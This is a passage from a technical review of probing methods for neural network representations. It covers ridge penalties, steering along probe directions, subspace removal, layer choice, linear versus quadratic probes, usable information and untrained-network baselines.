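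On Llama, the unpenalised probe spread its weight over many quiet directions that had little effect individually. They might still have had an effect together, so Emneby and colleagues ran distributed alignment search within the 100 directions with the most weight, which held 35 percent of the total squared weight. The search found no direction that noticeably changed the output. It also failed on the Markov model, within seven directions that held over 99.9 percent of the weight.

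Much of the covariance that the Llama probe used was probably due to chance. Of the 4,096 principal directions, 3,976 had a covariance with birth year within three standard errors of zero. Chance cannot explain the result on the Markov model, because its data contain every sequence. The paper does not identify the source of the small covariances in the Markov model.

The best penalty on Llama corresponds to $\lambda/n = 1.25$. At that strength, a principal direction with variance 0.021, similar to the variance along the unpenalised probe, keeps less than 2 percent of its weight, while one with variance 3.83, similar to the variance along the chosen ridge probe, keeps 75 percent.

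As the penalty grows further, the weights become proportional to the covariances, which favours high-variance directions. The highest-variance direction in Llama has a variance of 25,570, so with 8,000 examples, chance alone would typically give it a covariance of about 1.8 with birth year. A direction with variance 4 and a genuine correlation of 0.5 with birth year has a covariance of only 1.0. Under an extreme penalty, this direction would get less weight than the high-variance one, but at $\lambda/n = 1.25$ it gets over 2,000 times as much.

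This calculation probably explains part of the Llama result, where the ridge direction turned towards the one trained on interventions as the penalty grew, and then away again. On both networks, the intervention loss fell and then rose, while the probe loss only rose. On the Markov model, however, the angle did not widen again past the best penalty, so over-penalising must have raised the intervention loss there in some other way.

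### Limits of the evidence for ridge

The experiments cover one toy network and one attribute at one layer of one language model. The theory covers only regression and does not guarantee that ridge finds the directions a network uses. If a network relied on a low-variance direction, the penalty would suppress it too.

The need for intervention data also limits the method's practical value. Researchers who cannot run interventions have no comparable rule for choosing $\lambda$. If they can run them, they could use the intervention data to train a direction directly. Ridge still has only one setting to tune, and on Llama its direction predicts birth year much better than the direction trained on interventions, which explains only 31 percent of the variance. The reported intervention losses come from the same data used to choose $\lambda$, but this probably made little difference because there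 were only about a dozen candidates.

### Choosing the penalty by accuracy

In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead choose the penalty by validation accuracy. They train logistic probes with weight decay for six concepts in six language models and tune $\lambda$ separately for each layer. At the best layers, the tuned probes averaged 86.6 percent accuracy, compared with 83.6 percent for probes with a fixed weak penalty.

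Tuning also made the directions more stable. The researchers repeatedly removed a random 20 percent of the training data, refitted the probe and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting directions. The median was 0.90 with a tuned penalty and 0.81 with a fixed one. The difference between class averages was even more stable, at 0.99, although its accuracy was about four points lower than that of the tuned probes. A stable direction doesn't depend much on the particular training sample, but the network may still not use it.

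Gao and colleagues also use their directions to steer a model, adding a multiple of a direction to its activations to change what it writes. They count steering as successful when the probe's own probability reaches an extreme target, and they report a success rate of 100 percent. Adding $\alpha v$ to a representation raises the probe's score by $\alpha$ times the length of its weight vector, and the method calculates the $\alpha$ that reaches the target. Steering would therefore succeed by this measure even if the network ignored the direction.

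In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) tried to reduce speech recognition errors by pushing the representations of one group of speakers towards those of a group with fewer errors. After one such edit to the model Wav2Vec2, a probe on the next layer classified 99.87 percent of male speakers' recordings as female, up from 8.09 percent. But the word error rate did not improve, going from 36.76 to 36.88 percent.

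*RAPTOR* includes a small test of actual text. A language model rated the sentiment of movie reviews from 1 to 10 without knowing which method had produced them. The average was 1.74 without steering, 2.14 with a competing method and 2.88 with the tuned probe. This shows that the direction has some effect, but the test did not compare penalties, so it cannot show that the penalty that gives the most accurate probe is also the best one for steering.

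Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, make that comparison for classification. They calculate a family of directions,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the two class averages, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the classes and $I$ is the identity matrix. As in ridge regression, a small $\lambda$ gives quiet directions more weight, and a very large one leaves only $\Delta\mu$. To compare directions fairly, they adjusted the steering strength so that every direction changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

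They tested truthfulness and sentiment in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. At the main layer, steering always worked best with a larger $\lambda$ than probing did. Across ten layers per model, the best steering direction was at least as close to $\Delta\mu$ as the best probing direction in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. Choosing the penalty by probe performance would therefore usually make it too weak for steering in these models.

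It is less clear whether the penalty can also be too strong. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56 percent more strongly than $\Delta\mu$, but this gain shrank or disappeared when the researchers used matching texts for probing and steering. The directions were also calculated from a formula, and Sadeghi and Becker caution that trained logistic probes may behave differently when there are fewer examples than dimensions.

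### Removing a few directions or a single neuron

Rank and sparsity limits suggest a different intervention, which is to remove the few directions or neurons that a restricted probe needs. Hernandez and Andreas did this with BERT's last layer. They used a three-dimensional subspace that distinguishes types of verb and a four-dimensional one that distinguishes types of noun. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the edited representation is

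$$h' = (I - UU^\top)h.$$

They tested BERT on sentences such as "The author that the senators hurt is okay", in which a second noun could mislead the model about whether the verb should be singular or plural. They hid the subject or the verb and measured how strongly BERT preferred the correct form. Removing the noun subspace weakened its preference for the correct noun but hardly affected verbs, and removing the verb subspace did the reverse.

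BERT still assigned nearly as much probability to the correct part of speech in each position. Removing the noun subspace lowered the total probability of nouns in the subject position from 0.85 to 0.82, and removing the verb subspace lowered the total probability of verbs in the verb position from 0.54 to 0.50. Each edit, which removed less than 1 percent of the dimensions, therefore damaged mainly the distinction that the probe had learned. This is good evidence that BERT's final prediction step uses those directions, but it is not evidence about earlier layers.

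The researchers also tried iterative nullspace projection, which removes the directions a linear probe uses, trains a new probe on what remains and repeats until no linear probe beats guessing the most common label. This was less precise than targeting the smallest sufficient subspace because it had broader effects, lowering the probability of nouns to 0.74 and of verbs to 0.38.

However, removing a small subspace does not necessarily remove the information. Suppose a representation stores a label twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads only the first copy. Setting that copy to zero disables the probe, but a new probe can read the second copy perfectly. *Refit the Probe* tested for this by training a new probe after each edit. In a small transformer that tracks how deeply brackets are nested, removing the first probe's direction reduced the model's above-chance accuracy by almost a third,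 yet the new probe still scored 100 percent.

The reverse error is also possible. If a model encodes a property more than once, removing one copy can make the property look unnecessary because another copy remains. On the odd-or-even task and another task that involves combining permutations, removing one direction reduced small networks' above-chance accuracy by at most 5 percent. Iterative nullspace projection reduced it by 78 to 98 percent in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by less than 4 percent. These large reductions often required removing most of the 128 dimensions, and in many cases a new probe could still recover some of the information.

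The effect of removing a single neuron is also hard to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues took neurons that one-neuron probes had identified as detecting a particular context and set them to zero throughout the text. Zeroing the French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8 percent in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, but by only 0.2 percent in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The loss on other kinds of text barely changed, so the neurons do contribute specifically to processing their own contexts.

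The larger model has about 43 times as many neurons, and the effect of removing one was 40 times smaller. Other neurons may carry the same information, so the smaller effect does not show that the larger model makes less use of the fact that a text is French.

### The best layer to probe and the best layer to edit

Researchers often edit the layer where their probe is most accurate. *Refit the Probe* tested this choice on pretrained models fine-tuned on its artificial tasks. One of these models was Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer. The table gives the percentage of above-chance accuracy that each model lost when the researchers removed the probe's direction from a layer.

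| Model and task | Most accurate layer | Loss there | Layer with the largest loss | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, bracket depth | 11 | 18.6 | 7 | 30.2 |
| Pythia-410M, bracket depth | 22 | 3.8 | 9 | 21.2 |
| Mamba-130M, bracket depth | 23 | 0.7 | 19 | 46.3 |
| Pythia-160M, odd or even | 11 | 3.6 | 11 | 3.6 |
| Pythia-160M, permutations | 11 | 1.7 | 11 | 1.7 |

The two layers differ in all three models on bracket depth, but they are the same in Pythia-160M on the other tasks, where the losses are small. The largest losses vary widely, with standard deviations of about 20 points over four training runs.

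Part of the difference comes from near-ties in probe accuracy. In Pythia-160M, the bracket probe's accuracy is close to its maximum from layer 6 onwards. To name a single layer, the paper takes the earliest one within half a point of the best. For this model, that layer falls between 6 and 10, depending on the training run. The range includes layer 7, where removal did the most damage. For Mamba, the same rule gives layers 20 to 23, just after the layer with the largest loss.

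Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) report a larger mismatch in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, a study of models that process text, sound and images. Emotion probes on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B worked best at the last of its 28 layers. Adding a direction for joy there raised the measured probability of joy in the model's text by 0.02, no more than a random direction did. Adding it at four earlier layers raised the probability by 0.55, which the paper describes as a 26-fold difference.

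That comparison changes both the position and the number of layers. With a single layer in the middle of the network, the increase was 0.15, about seven times the effect at the last layer, but the confidence interval just included zero. Steering also works less well at the last layer because no later layers can process the edit. In MiniCPM, another of the three models tested, the order was reversed, with the best layer for steering coming after the best layer for probing.

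Bourrel and colleagues compared probe accuracy with the benefit of steering at every layer of their speech models. For speaker sex in Whisper, the two were unrelated, with a Spearman correlation of 0.004. The probe was most accurate at layer 9, and steering worked best at layer 23. For speaker age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, and the best layers were 13 for the probe and 12 for steering. Probe accuracy can therefore help narrow down which layer to steer in some models, but these results give no way to predict which models.

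Editing a single layer may not be enough, even if it is the right one. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering along probe weights at one layer did not change the model's behaviour, although the probes were close to their best there. Probes on later layers detected the effect at first, but it faded within a few layers. Steering a range of layers made the effect last until the output.

A tighter rank limit can make probe accuracy a better guide to where to intervene. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) probed Chameleon-7B, a model for text and images. Interventions showed that some layers mattered more than others, but a probe that could use every dimension scored 100 percent at all of them, so its accuracy could not help to choose among them. The paper recommends looking first at layers where a probe limited to one chosen direction still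 works. This guide failed in a second model, BAGEL, where the one-dimensional probe scored 73 percent at the layer of interest but interventions there had no selective effect.

Some researchers now choose layers for detection and steering separately. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) selects one layer for detection based on how well a probe performs there. For steering, it measures the effect of an edit at every layer and uses the five consecutive layers with the largest total effect.

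## Is linearity a principled limit on a probe?

Most of the intervention studies used linear probes, which makes sense because a researcher who edits a network along a direction needs a probe that supplies that direction. The reason to rule out nonlinear probes is less clear when the researcher only wants to measure what a layer encodes. Defenders of the linear limit base their arguments on how networks produce their output, memorisation, symmetries between networks and the structure of transformers. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues reject the limit and recommend the most accurate probe available.

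### What the final layer reads

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a linear classifier on each layer of several image-recognition networks and compared these probes to thermometers placed at different points. These networks end with a linear classifier, so training pushes the layer before it to make the image categories linearly separable. A linear probe on an earlier layer therefore measures how close that layer's representation is to one the final classifier could use.

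In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, the probes' error fell from 99 percent on the raw image to 31 percent after the last block of layers, rising only once, by one point. No layer can add information about the image, so the improvement must come from a format the probes can use more easily. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the same file's bytes. The printout holds at least as much information, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the photograph.

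The argument is weaker for intermediate layers. Alain and Bengio themselves describe linear separability there as a by-product, since the training loss rewards it only at the final layer. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, object that there is no reason for most intermediate layers to represent a property linearly, so a linear probe's failure doesn't show that the layer fails to encode it. For example, a word embedding might encode a part of speech in a form that only the recurrent layer above can decode, using the context it has stored. A probe on the embedding would lack that context and fail, while a probe on the recurrent layer would succeed, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the part of speech itself comes from context.

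Saphra and Lopez prefer to train a separate network to predict the tags and measure how strongly its layers correlate with the language model's. Their method finds weighted sums of each layer's activations that correlate with each other, so it still assumes a linear relation, but between two networks instead of between a layer and a label.

Even at the final layer, the argument covers only what the network learns to output. Alain and Bengio probed for the categories their networks were trained on, but most language studies probe for something else, such as parts of speech in a model that predicts words. Steier (2026), in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, shows how much this matters in networks that predict the properties of molecules. After removing the linear contribution of chemical composition, Steier trained linear probes on the final layer to predict the HOMO-LUMO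 gap, the difference between two energy levels of a molecule's electrons. The probes explained 53 percent of the gap's variance in a network trained to predict the gap, and 31 percent in a network of the same design trained to predict total energy. In a second design, the figures were 44 percent and 8 to 10 percent.

### Memorisation and ease of training

Linear probes usually memorise less than MLPs, but Hewitt and Liang's sweep showed they still memorise a great deal. A linear probe's capacity also grows with the width of the layer, so restricting a probe to be linear sets a different limit in each network. It can fit any binary labelling of 769 points in general position in BERT-base, and of 4,097 points in Llama 3 8B.

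Researchers combined the linear limit with a second restriction from the beginning. Some early layers of Inception v3, an image network, have hundreds of thousands of features or more, so Alain and Bengio gave each probe a random selection of 1,000. This saved memory and reduced the risk of overfitting.

Alain and Bengio also favour linear probes because their training loss is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. They thought it premature to use probes with several layers, which lack this property. Convexity is an advantage, since a low score from an MLP may only mean that it trained badly, as probably happened with some of Li and Subramani's probes on Qwen. But some nonlinear probes have convex losses too. A quadratic probe with freely chosen coefficients does, because it is a linear probe on the activations and their products.

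### Symmetry allows polynomials as well

Lee and Kondor derive the permitted probes from two requirements. The first rests on their result that the final representations of two models with identical outputs differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift. If $\gamma(x)$ and $\gamma_*(x)$ are the two representations of an input $x$, and $\Lambda$ and $\Lambda_*$ are the models' output matrices, identical scores mean that

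$$\Lambda_*\gamma_*(x) = \Lambda\gamma(x).$$

Suppose that both matrices have full rank $d$ and that the representations span all $d$ dimensions. Solving the equation gives

$$\gamma_*(x) = (\Lambda_*^\top\Lambda_*)^{-1}\Lambda_*^\top\Lambda\,\gamma(x),$$

where the matrix in front of $\gamma(x)$ is the linear map. Constants in the output layer allow the shift, which makes the map affine. Lee and Kondor therefore require that if a family contains a probe $f(h)$, it also contains $f(g(h))$ for every invertible affine map $g$.

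The family of all continuous functions meets this requirement, so they also require the probe to be shallow. By this they mean that the family is a finite-dimensional linear space, so every probe is a weighted sum of the same finite list of functions. They prove that, apart from the trivial family that contains only zero, the only families of continuous, single-output probes that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to some fixed degree.

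Functions of a single activation $x$ show why. Shifting $x^2$ by one gives $x^2 + 2x + 1$, which is a weighted sum of $x^2$, $x$ and 1, so the list stays finite. Shifting the rectifier $\max(0, x)$ moves its kink, and no weighted sum of rectifiers with kinks elsewhere can reproduce the result, so the list would never end. Shifting a sine wave keeps the list finite, because $\sin(x+b)$ is a weighted sum of $\sin x$ and $\cos x$. But rescaling $x$ produces $\sin 2x$, $\sin 3x$ and so on, none of which is a weighted sum of the others, so the list would again never end.

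Polynomials of degree 0 are constants, those of degree at most 1 are the linear probes, and degree 2 adds products of pairs of activations. Linear probes are thus the simplest useful family in this series, and the symmetry gives no reason to stop at degree 1.

This proof depends heavily on its definition of "shallow". An MLP with ten hidden units also meets the symmetry requirement, because its first weight matrix can absorb any affine change. The theorem excludes it only because adding two such MLPs gives one with up to 20 hidden units, so the family is not a linear space. A finite-dimensional family can also be very large. On 768 activations, a full quadratic probe has 296,065 coefficients per output, compared with 769 for a linear probe.

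Lee and Kondor therefore recommend a quadratic probe with few products. With a single product, it has the form

$$f(h) = (u^\top h + a)(v^\top h + b) + w^\top h + c.$$

This rank-one family isn't a linear space either, since adding two such probes generally gives two products, but affine changes leave it intact.

A standard test for such probes is exclusive or (XOR), which is true when two yes-or-no features differ. If $a$ and $b$ are each +1 or −1, they match exactly when $ab = 1$, and no weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ can separate the matching cases from the differing ones. When Lee and Kondor embedded two such features in 64 dimensions, a linear probe scored 50 percent and a full quadratic probe scored 100 percent.

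They ran a more realistic test on three Pythia language models. They trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties of single words and applied each one to a subject and a verb, which gave 60 scores. A second probe had to predict from these scores whether the two words agreed in number. The table gives the second probe's AUROC.

| Model | Linear | Full quadratic | Rank-one quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
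| Pythia 70M | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

The rank-one probe beats the linear one by 16.8 to 20.0 points. It also beats the full quadratic probe, which has 1,891 coefficients here and fits its training data almost perfectly.

Agreement is a degree-2 problem by design, because it depends on the product of the two words' grammatical numbers. Lee and Kondor also paired subjects with verbs from other sentences, so the language model never processed the two words of a pair together. The result therefore shows that a linear probe can miss a relation between two features even when each is linearly encoded, but it doesn't show that Pythia encodes agreement nonlinearly.

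The symmetry is exact only at the final layer. Lee and Kondor expect that middle layers may obey weaker or approximate symmetries, which could allow other families of probes. For example, coordinate changes inside a layer that only reorder or rescale neurons don't change how many neurons a probe uses, so sparse probes would be allowed there.

### Linear connections inside a transformer

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the architecture of transformers explains why linear probes succeed. Two of the main routes out of the residual stream are linear. One is the pair of matrices through which an attention head copies information from one word's position to another, and the other is the final matrix that produces the word scores. If such a route reads a feature from the representation $h(c)$ of a word in context $c$, its output is a weighted sum,

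$$o(c) = w^\top h(c).$$

Any two contexts that require the same output must have the same component along $w$, whatever else differs between them. The feature therefore has a direction that works in every context.

The proof's weak point is its assumption that a linear route can decode the feature. It shows that linearly decodable features have a stable direction, but not which features are linearly decodable. Saurez and colleagues also exclude features that act through nonlinear gating, such as an attention head's selection of which words to attend to. That selection depends on $h_i^\top A h_j$, a product of two representations, so the network itself extracts some information with a function of degree 2.

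The neurons within each layer also read the stream through weighted sums before applying their nonlinear function. A single neuron can therefore detect only what is linearly separable, but several together can do more. With $a$ and $b$ again equal to +1 or −1, the sum of two rectified neurons,

$$\max(0, a+b) + \max(0, -a-b),$$

is 2 when the features match and 0 when they differ. A layer can thus use information that no linear probe on its input could find.

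Saurez and colleagues illustrate this with a two-layer transformer trained to divide numbers modulo 97, using an MLP in place of the usual linear output layer. The network reached about 95 percent accuracy, while a linear probe on the same representations reached about 20 percent. This gap could not occur with a linear output layer, because that layer is itself a linear probe for the answer. The linear probe succeeded only in some training runs, when the network arranged the numbers in a circle. The experiment also supports Saphra and Lopez's objection that a representation feeding into a nonlinear component doesn't have to be linearly readable.

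Saurez and colleagues also provide evidence that many features are linear in practice. They took the activations for a class name such as "France", subtracted the average over all the class names and used the result as a direction. In Llama 3 8B, these untrained directions matched 83 percent of phrases such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower" to the right one of five countries, and 52 percent of emotional sentences to the right one of six classes. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best attention head. But a probe without trained weights cannot have memorised its labels, so the result is stronger evidence of linear structure than the same accuracy from a trained probe.

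### Features that are linear under only one description

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent features as directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) count 612 papers that used the term by December 2025. They point out that the existing theoretical guarantees apply only to the last layer, although many authors cite them when studying earlier layers.

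In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues probed a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy when classifying stones as black or white, but 99 percent when classifying them as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

If black moves next, the current player's stones are black; otherwise they are white. A stone's colour therefore depends on ownership and turn together, in the same XOR pattern as before. A researcher who probed only for black and white might have concluded that the network encodes the board nonlinearly, or barely at all. A quadratic probe could in principle recover colour by multiplying ownership by turn, if turn is also linearly encoded.

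A linear probe can easily identify some features that Lee and colleagues list as nonlinear. For example, several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. No single direction puts the seven days in order, but a linear probe with seven outputs can identify each day, because a straight line can separate any point on a circle from the other points.

Concentric arrangements, which the survey reports for word position in a recurrent network, are harder for a linear probe because the distance from the centre carries the information. A linear probe cannot separate an inner ring from one that surrounds it, but a quadratic probe can, using $x^2 + y^2$. A linear probe's success therefore doesn't show that a single meaningful direction exists, and a nonlinear arrangement doesn't always make a linear probe fail.

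### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel and colleagues object to all such limits because they understand probing as estimating mutual information. The loss $H_q(T\mid R)$ of a probe $q$ exceeds the true uncertainty about the tags by the probe's fitting error, which is never negative, so

$$H(T) - H_q(T\mid R) \leq I(T;R).$$

A researcher can measure the left side, which gets closer to the true information on the right as the probe improves. On this view, whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task is a false choice, because both amount to a better approximation of the true tag probabilities.

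The usual reply uses Pimentel and colleagues' own theorem that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does. So does any other lossless encoding, such as the output of an untrained network or an encrypted copy of the text. With perfect probes, all of these would score the same. *Pareto Probing*, published later the same year with the same first author, accepts this reply and concludes that maximising accuracy alone reveals something about the sentence but nothing about the representation.

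The problem also appears in experiments. For each of 11 languages, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 MLPs on multilingual BERT and 50 on fastText vectors, which ignore context, and kept the best MLP for each representation. In theory, BERT cannot contain less information than fastText, because one can recover the word from its BERT vector and look up its fastText vector. But for part-of-speech tagging, BERT did better in only five languages. In Turkish, the remaining uncertainty about the tag was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 bits with fastText.

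Pimentel and colleagues attribute these impossible results to the difficulty of learning the required functions from limited data. On dependency labels, BERT was ahead in every language, but by at most 12 percent of the total uncertainty. The experiments therefore measured how much a certain kind of MLP could learn from a treebank of a certain size. A researcher who tries to use the best possible probe still ends up with one restricted by the available data and the search over designs, rather than by an explicit choice.

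### Usable information

If every practical estimate depends on the probe, one option is to include the probe in the definition. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, do this by fixing a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors. The family must let the predictor ignore the input if it chooses. The remaining uncertainty about $Y$ is the lowest expected loss that any member can reach,

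$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big],$$

and the usable information is the improvement over the best prediction without the input:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

If $\mathcal V$ contains every predictor, the usable information is ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal V$ contains only Gaussians with variance 1/2 whose mean is a linear function of the input, the loss is the squared error plus a constant. The usable information is then the variance of $Y$ minus the variance the best linear regression leaves unexplained, which equals $R^2$ times the variance of $Y$. The score of a linear regression probe and mutual information are therefore both measures of usable information, calculated for different families of predictors.

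Under this definition, processing can create information. In Xu and colleagues' example, an encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with any label, but only the plain text is useful to a reader with limited computing power. The XOR example shows the same effect. Suppose a layer holds two random features $a$ and $b$, each +1 or −1, and the label is whether they match. A linear probe gets 0 bits and a quadratic probe gets 1 bit. If the next layer adds a neuron for $ab$, the linear probe also gets 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit in both layers, so only the linear probe's score reflects the added computation.

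This definition answers a complaint by Pimentel and colleagues that nobody had defined ease of extraction, though they mention Xu and colleagues in a footnote as a possible exception. It makes a linear score a correct measure of the information a linear probe can extract, rather than a flawed estimate of the total information. But it gives no reason to prefer linear probes to quadratic ones, so the researcher still has to defend the choice of family.

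Xu and colleagues do give one general argument for small families, which is that researchers can estimate their scores more reliably. If all log-probabilities lie between $-B$ and $B$, then with probability at least $1-2\delta$ the error of an estimate from $n$ examples is at most

$$4\,\mathfrak{R}_n + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_n$ measures how well the family's log-probabilities can match random plus and minus signs. It resembles accuracy on a control task, except that each example gets its own random sign, whereas a control task gives every occurrence of a word the same random label.

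For linear regression, Xu and colleagues derive an error bound that does not depend directly on the number of dimensions, by capping the total size of the weights at one and assuming that the vectors have limited length. The cap on the weights, not linearity alone, therefore stops the bound from growing with the width of the layer. This is a good theoretical reason to combine a linear probe with weight decay.

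### Untrained networks can look linear too

Even a nearly perfect linear probe doesn't show that a network has organised its representation around a property. Alain and Bengio noticed an early sign of this in a small handwritten-digit classifier. Before training, probes on its randomly initialised layers had an error of 2 percent, compared with 8 percent for probes on the raw images.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain why this happens. A wide layer with random weights computes many different nonlinear functions of its input. A weighted sum of enough of these functions can approximate almost any smooth function, including those that recover the quantities that generated the input. They tested this by scrambling two hidden numbers with a fixed set of 256 random cosine waves and feeding the result to a small network. Linear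 probes recovered both numbers almost perfectly from an untrained network once it had about 100 neurons.

To distinguish trained from random networks, they reverse the probe and predict the activations from the hidden numbers. The reverse $R^2$ is the share of the representation's total variance that the numbers explain linearly. The results below are for networks with 1,024 neurons. Weight decay here applies to training the network, not the probe.

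| Network | Forward $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | about 1 | about 0.2 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.7841 |
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.9935 |

In the network trained with weight decay, nearly all the variation in 1,024 neurons reflects the two numbers. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that reading a number from a low-variance direction requires large weights, so a penalty on the network's output weights pushes the numbers into high-variance directions. Weight decay on a probe also favours high-variance directions, but ones that already exist in the network.

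The width of 100 applies to a toy problem with two smoothly varying quantities. In DINOv3, a pretrained vision model with 768-dimensional vectors, linear probes for the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes reached an average $R^2$ of 0.88, compared with 0.33 on an untrained copy with random weights. The untrained copy's score rose to 0.66 when Kutluozen and colleagues chose the ridge penalty by cross-validation instead of fixing it in advance. Much of the apparent benefit of pretraining therefore came from a penalty that was too strong for the random features.

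The reverse scores were 0.18 for the trained model and 0.02 for the untrained one. At most, the 12 positions could explain the variance in the representation's 12 highest-variance directions. On one of the two sets of scenes, the trained model reached 35 percent of that maximum and the untrained one 5 percent. Training clearly increased the share of variance that the positions explain, but most of the variance has other sources.

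A low reverse score does not rule out a linear representation in the usual sense. Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, and one of them equals the property exactly. The forward $R^2$ is 1 and the reverse $R^2$ is only 0.01, but most people would still say that this neuron represents the property linearly. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure underrates features in quiet or rarely active directions.

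The reverse score doesn't always favour trained networks either. On two standard sets of test images, probes decoded the factors better from a pretrained model than from its untrained copy, but the untrained copy had the higher reverse score. The test is best for showing whether a property dominates a representation, which is a stronger claim than most probing studies need.

### What linear removal leaves behind

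Nonlinear probes can also cause confusion when researchers first remove a variable from the representation. Steier wanted to know how much molecular networks encode about a molecule's geometry, apart from its composition. Steier used linear regression to predict each activation from the composition (the shares of five chemical elements and the number of atoms) and kept only the residuals.

As a check, Steier probed the remainder for average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. Ridge regression could not predict it, with an $R^2$ of about −0.003. Gradient boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees into a nonlinear predictor, reached an $R^2$ of 0.68 to 0.95 in the six networks tested.

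An invented example shows how an activation can still carry information about a variable after the variable's linear effect is subtracted. Suppose molecules contain 0, 1, 2 or 3 oxygen atoms with equal frequency, and one neuron's activation is the cube of that number. The best linear prediction of the activation from the number of oxygen atoms leaves the following remainders.

| Oxygen atoms | Activation | Linear prediction | Remainder |
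|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4.2 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.6 | −3.6 |
| 2 | 8 | 13.4 | −5.4 |
| 3 | 27 | 22.2 | 4.8 |

The remainder has zero correlation with the number of oxygen atoms, so a linear probe explains none of the variance in that number. But the remainder's four values are all different, so a decision tree can identify the number every time.

Steier describes the trees' scores as inflated and recommends linear probes for this kind of work. That is sound advice if the aim is to attribute the remainder to geometry, because trees would count leftover information about composition as geometric. But the trees did detect information that was still there. Ridge regression was bound to score zero, because average atomic mass is a weighted sum of the element shares, and linear regression leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with every such sum. A linear probe that fails after linear removal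 therefore confirms that the removal worked as designed, but does not show whether a later nonlinear layer could recover the variable.

Steier's other check avoids the problem by using pairs of isomers, which are molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements. The probe must pick the isomer with the larger HOMO-LUMO gap. Both isomers have the same composition, so composition cannot help any probe choose between them, linear or not. In the best network, a linear probe on the remainder ordered 94.6 percent of pairs correctly. When researchers can find matched examples like these, they don't need to restrict the probe to linear functions to guard against the confounding variable.

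### Which questions a linear limit answers

Restricting a probe to linear functions is well founded when the question is about what a linear function can extract. For example, the question may be whether a low-compute linear monitor would detect a property, whether there is a direction to edit, or what the network's output matrix could extract from the final layer. In a middle layer, a linear probe shows whether a property is available to a single neuron of the next layer, since that neuron also starts from a weighted sum. These reasons hold even if linear probes can memorise.

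A linear probe's failure is weak evidence that a property is absent, as the Othello and modular division networks show. One follow-up that takes little compute is to train a rank-one quadratic probe on the same layer. If it outperforms the linear probe by much more on the real task than on a control task, the layer probably encodes the ingredients of the property but has not combined them. If the gain is equal on both tasks, the extra capacity may only be helping the probe memorise.

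A linear probe's success doesn't show that training produced the property or that the representation is organised around it. Running the same probe on an untrained network checks the first, and the reverse test checks the second. Lee and colleagues argue that any claim about a linear representation should specify the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the data. It should also specify the probe's penalty, since changing it doubled the score of the untrained DINOv3.
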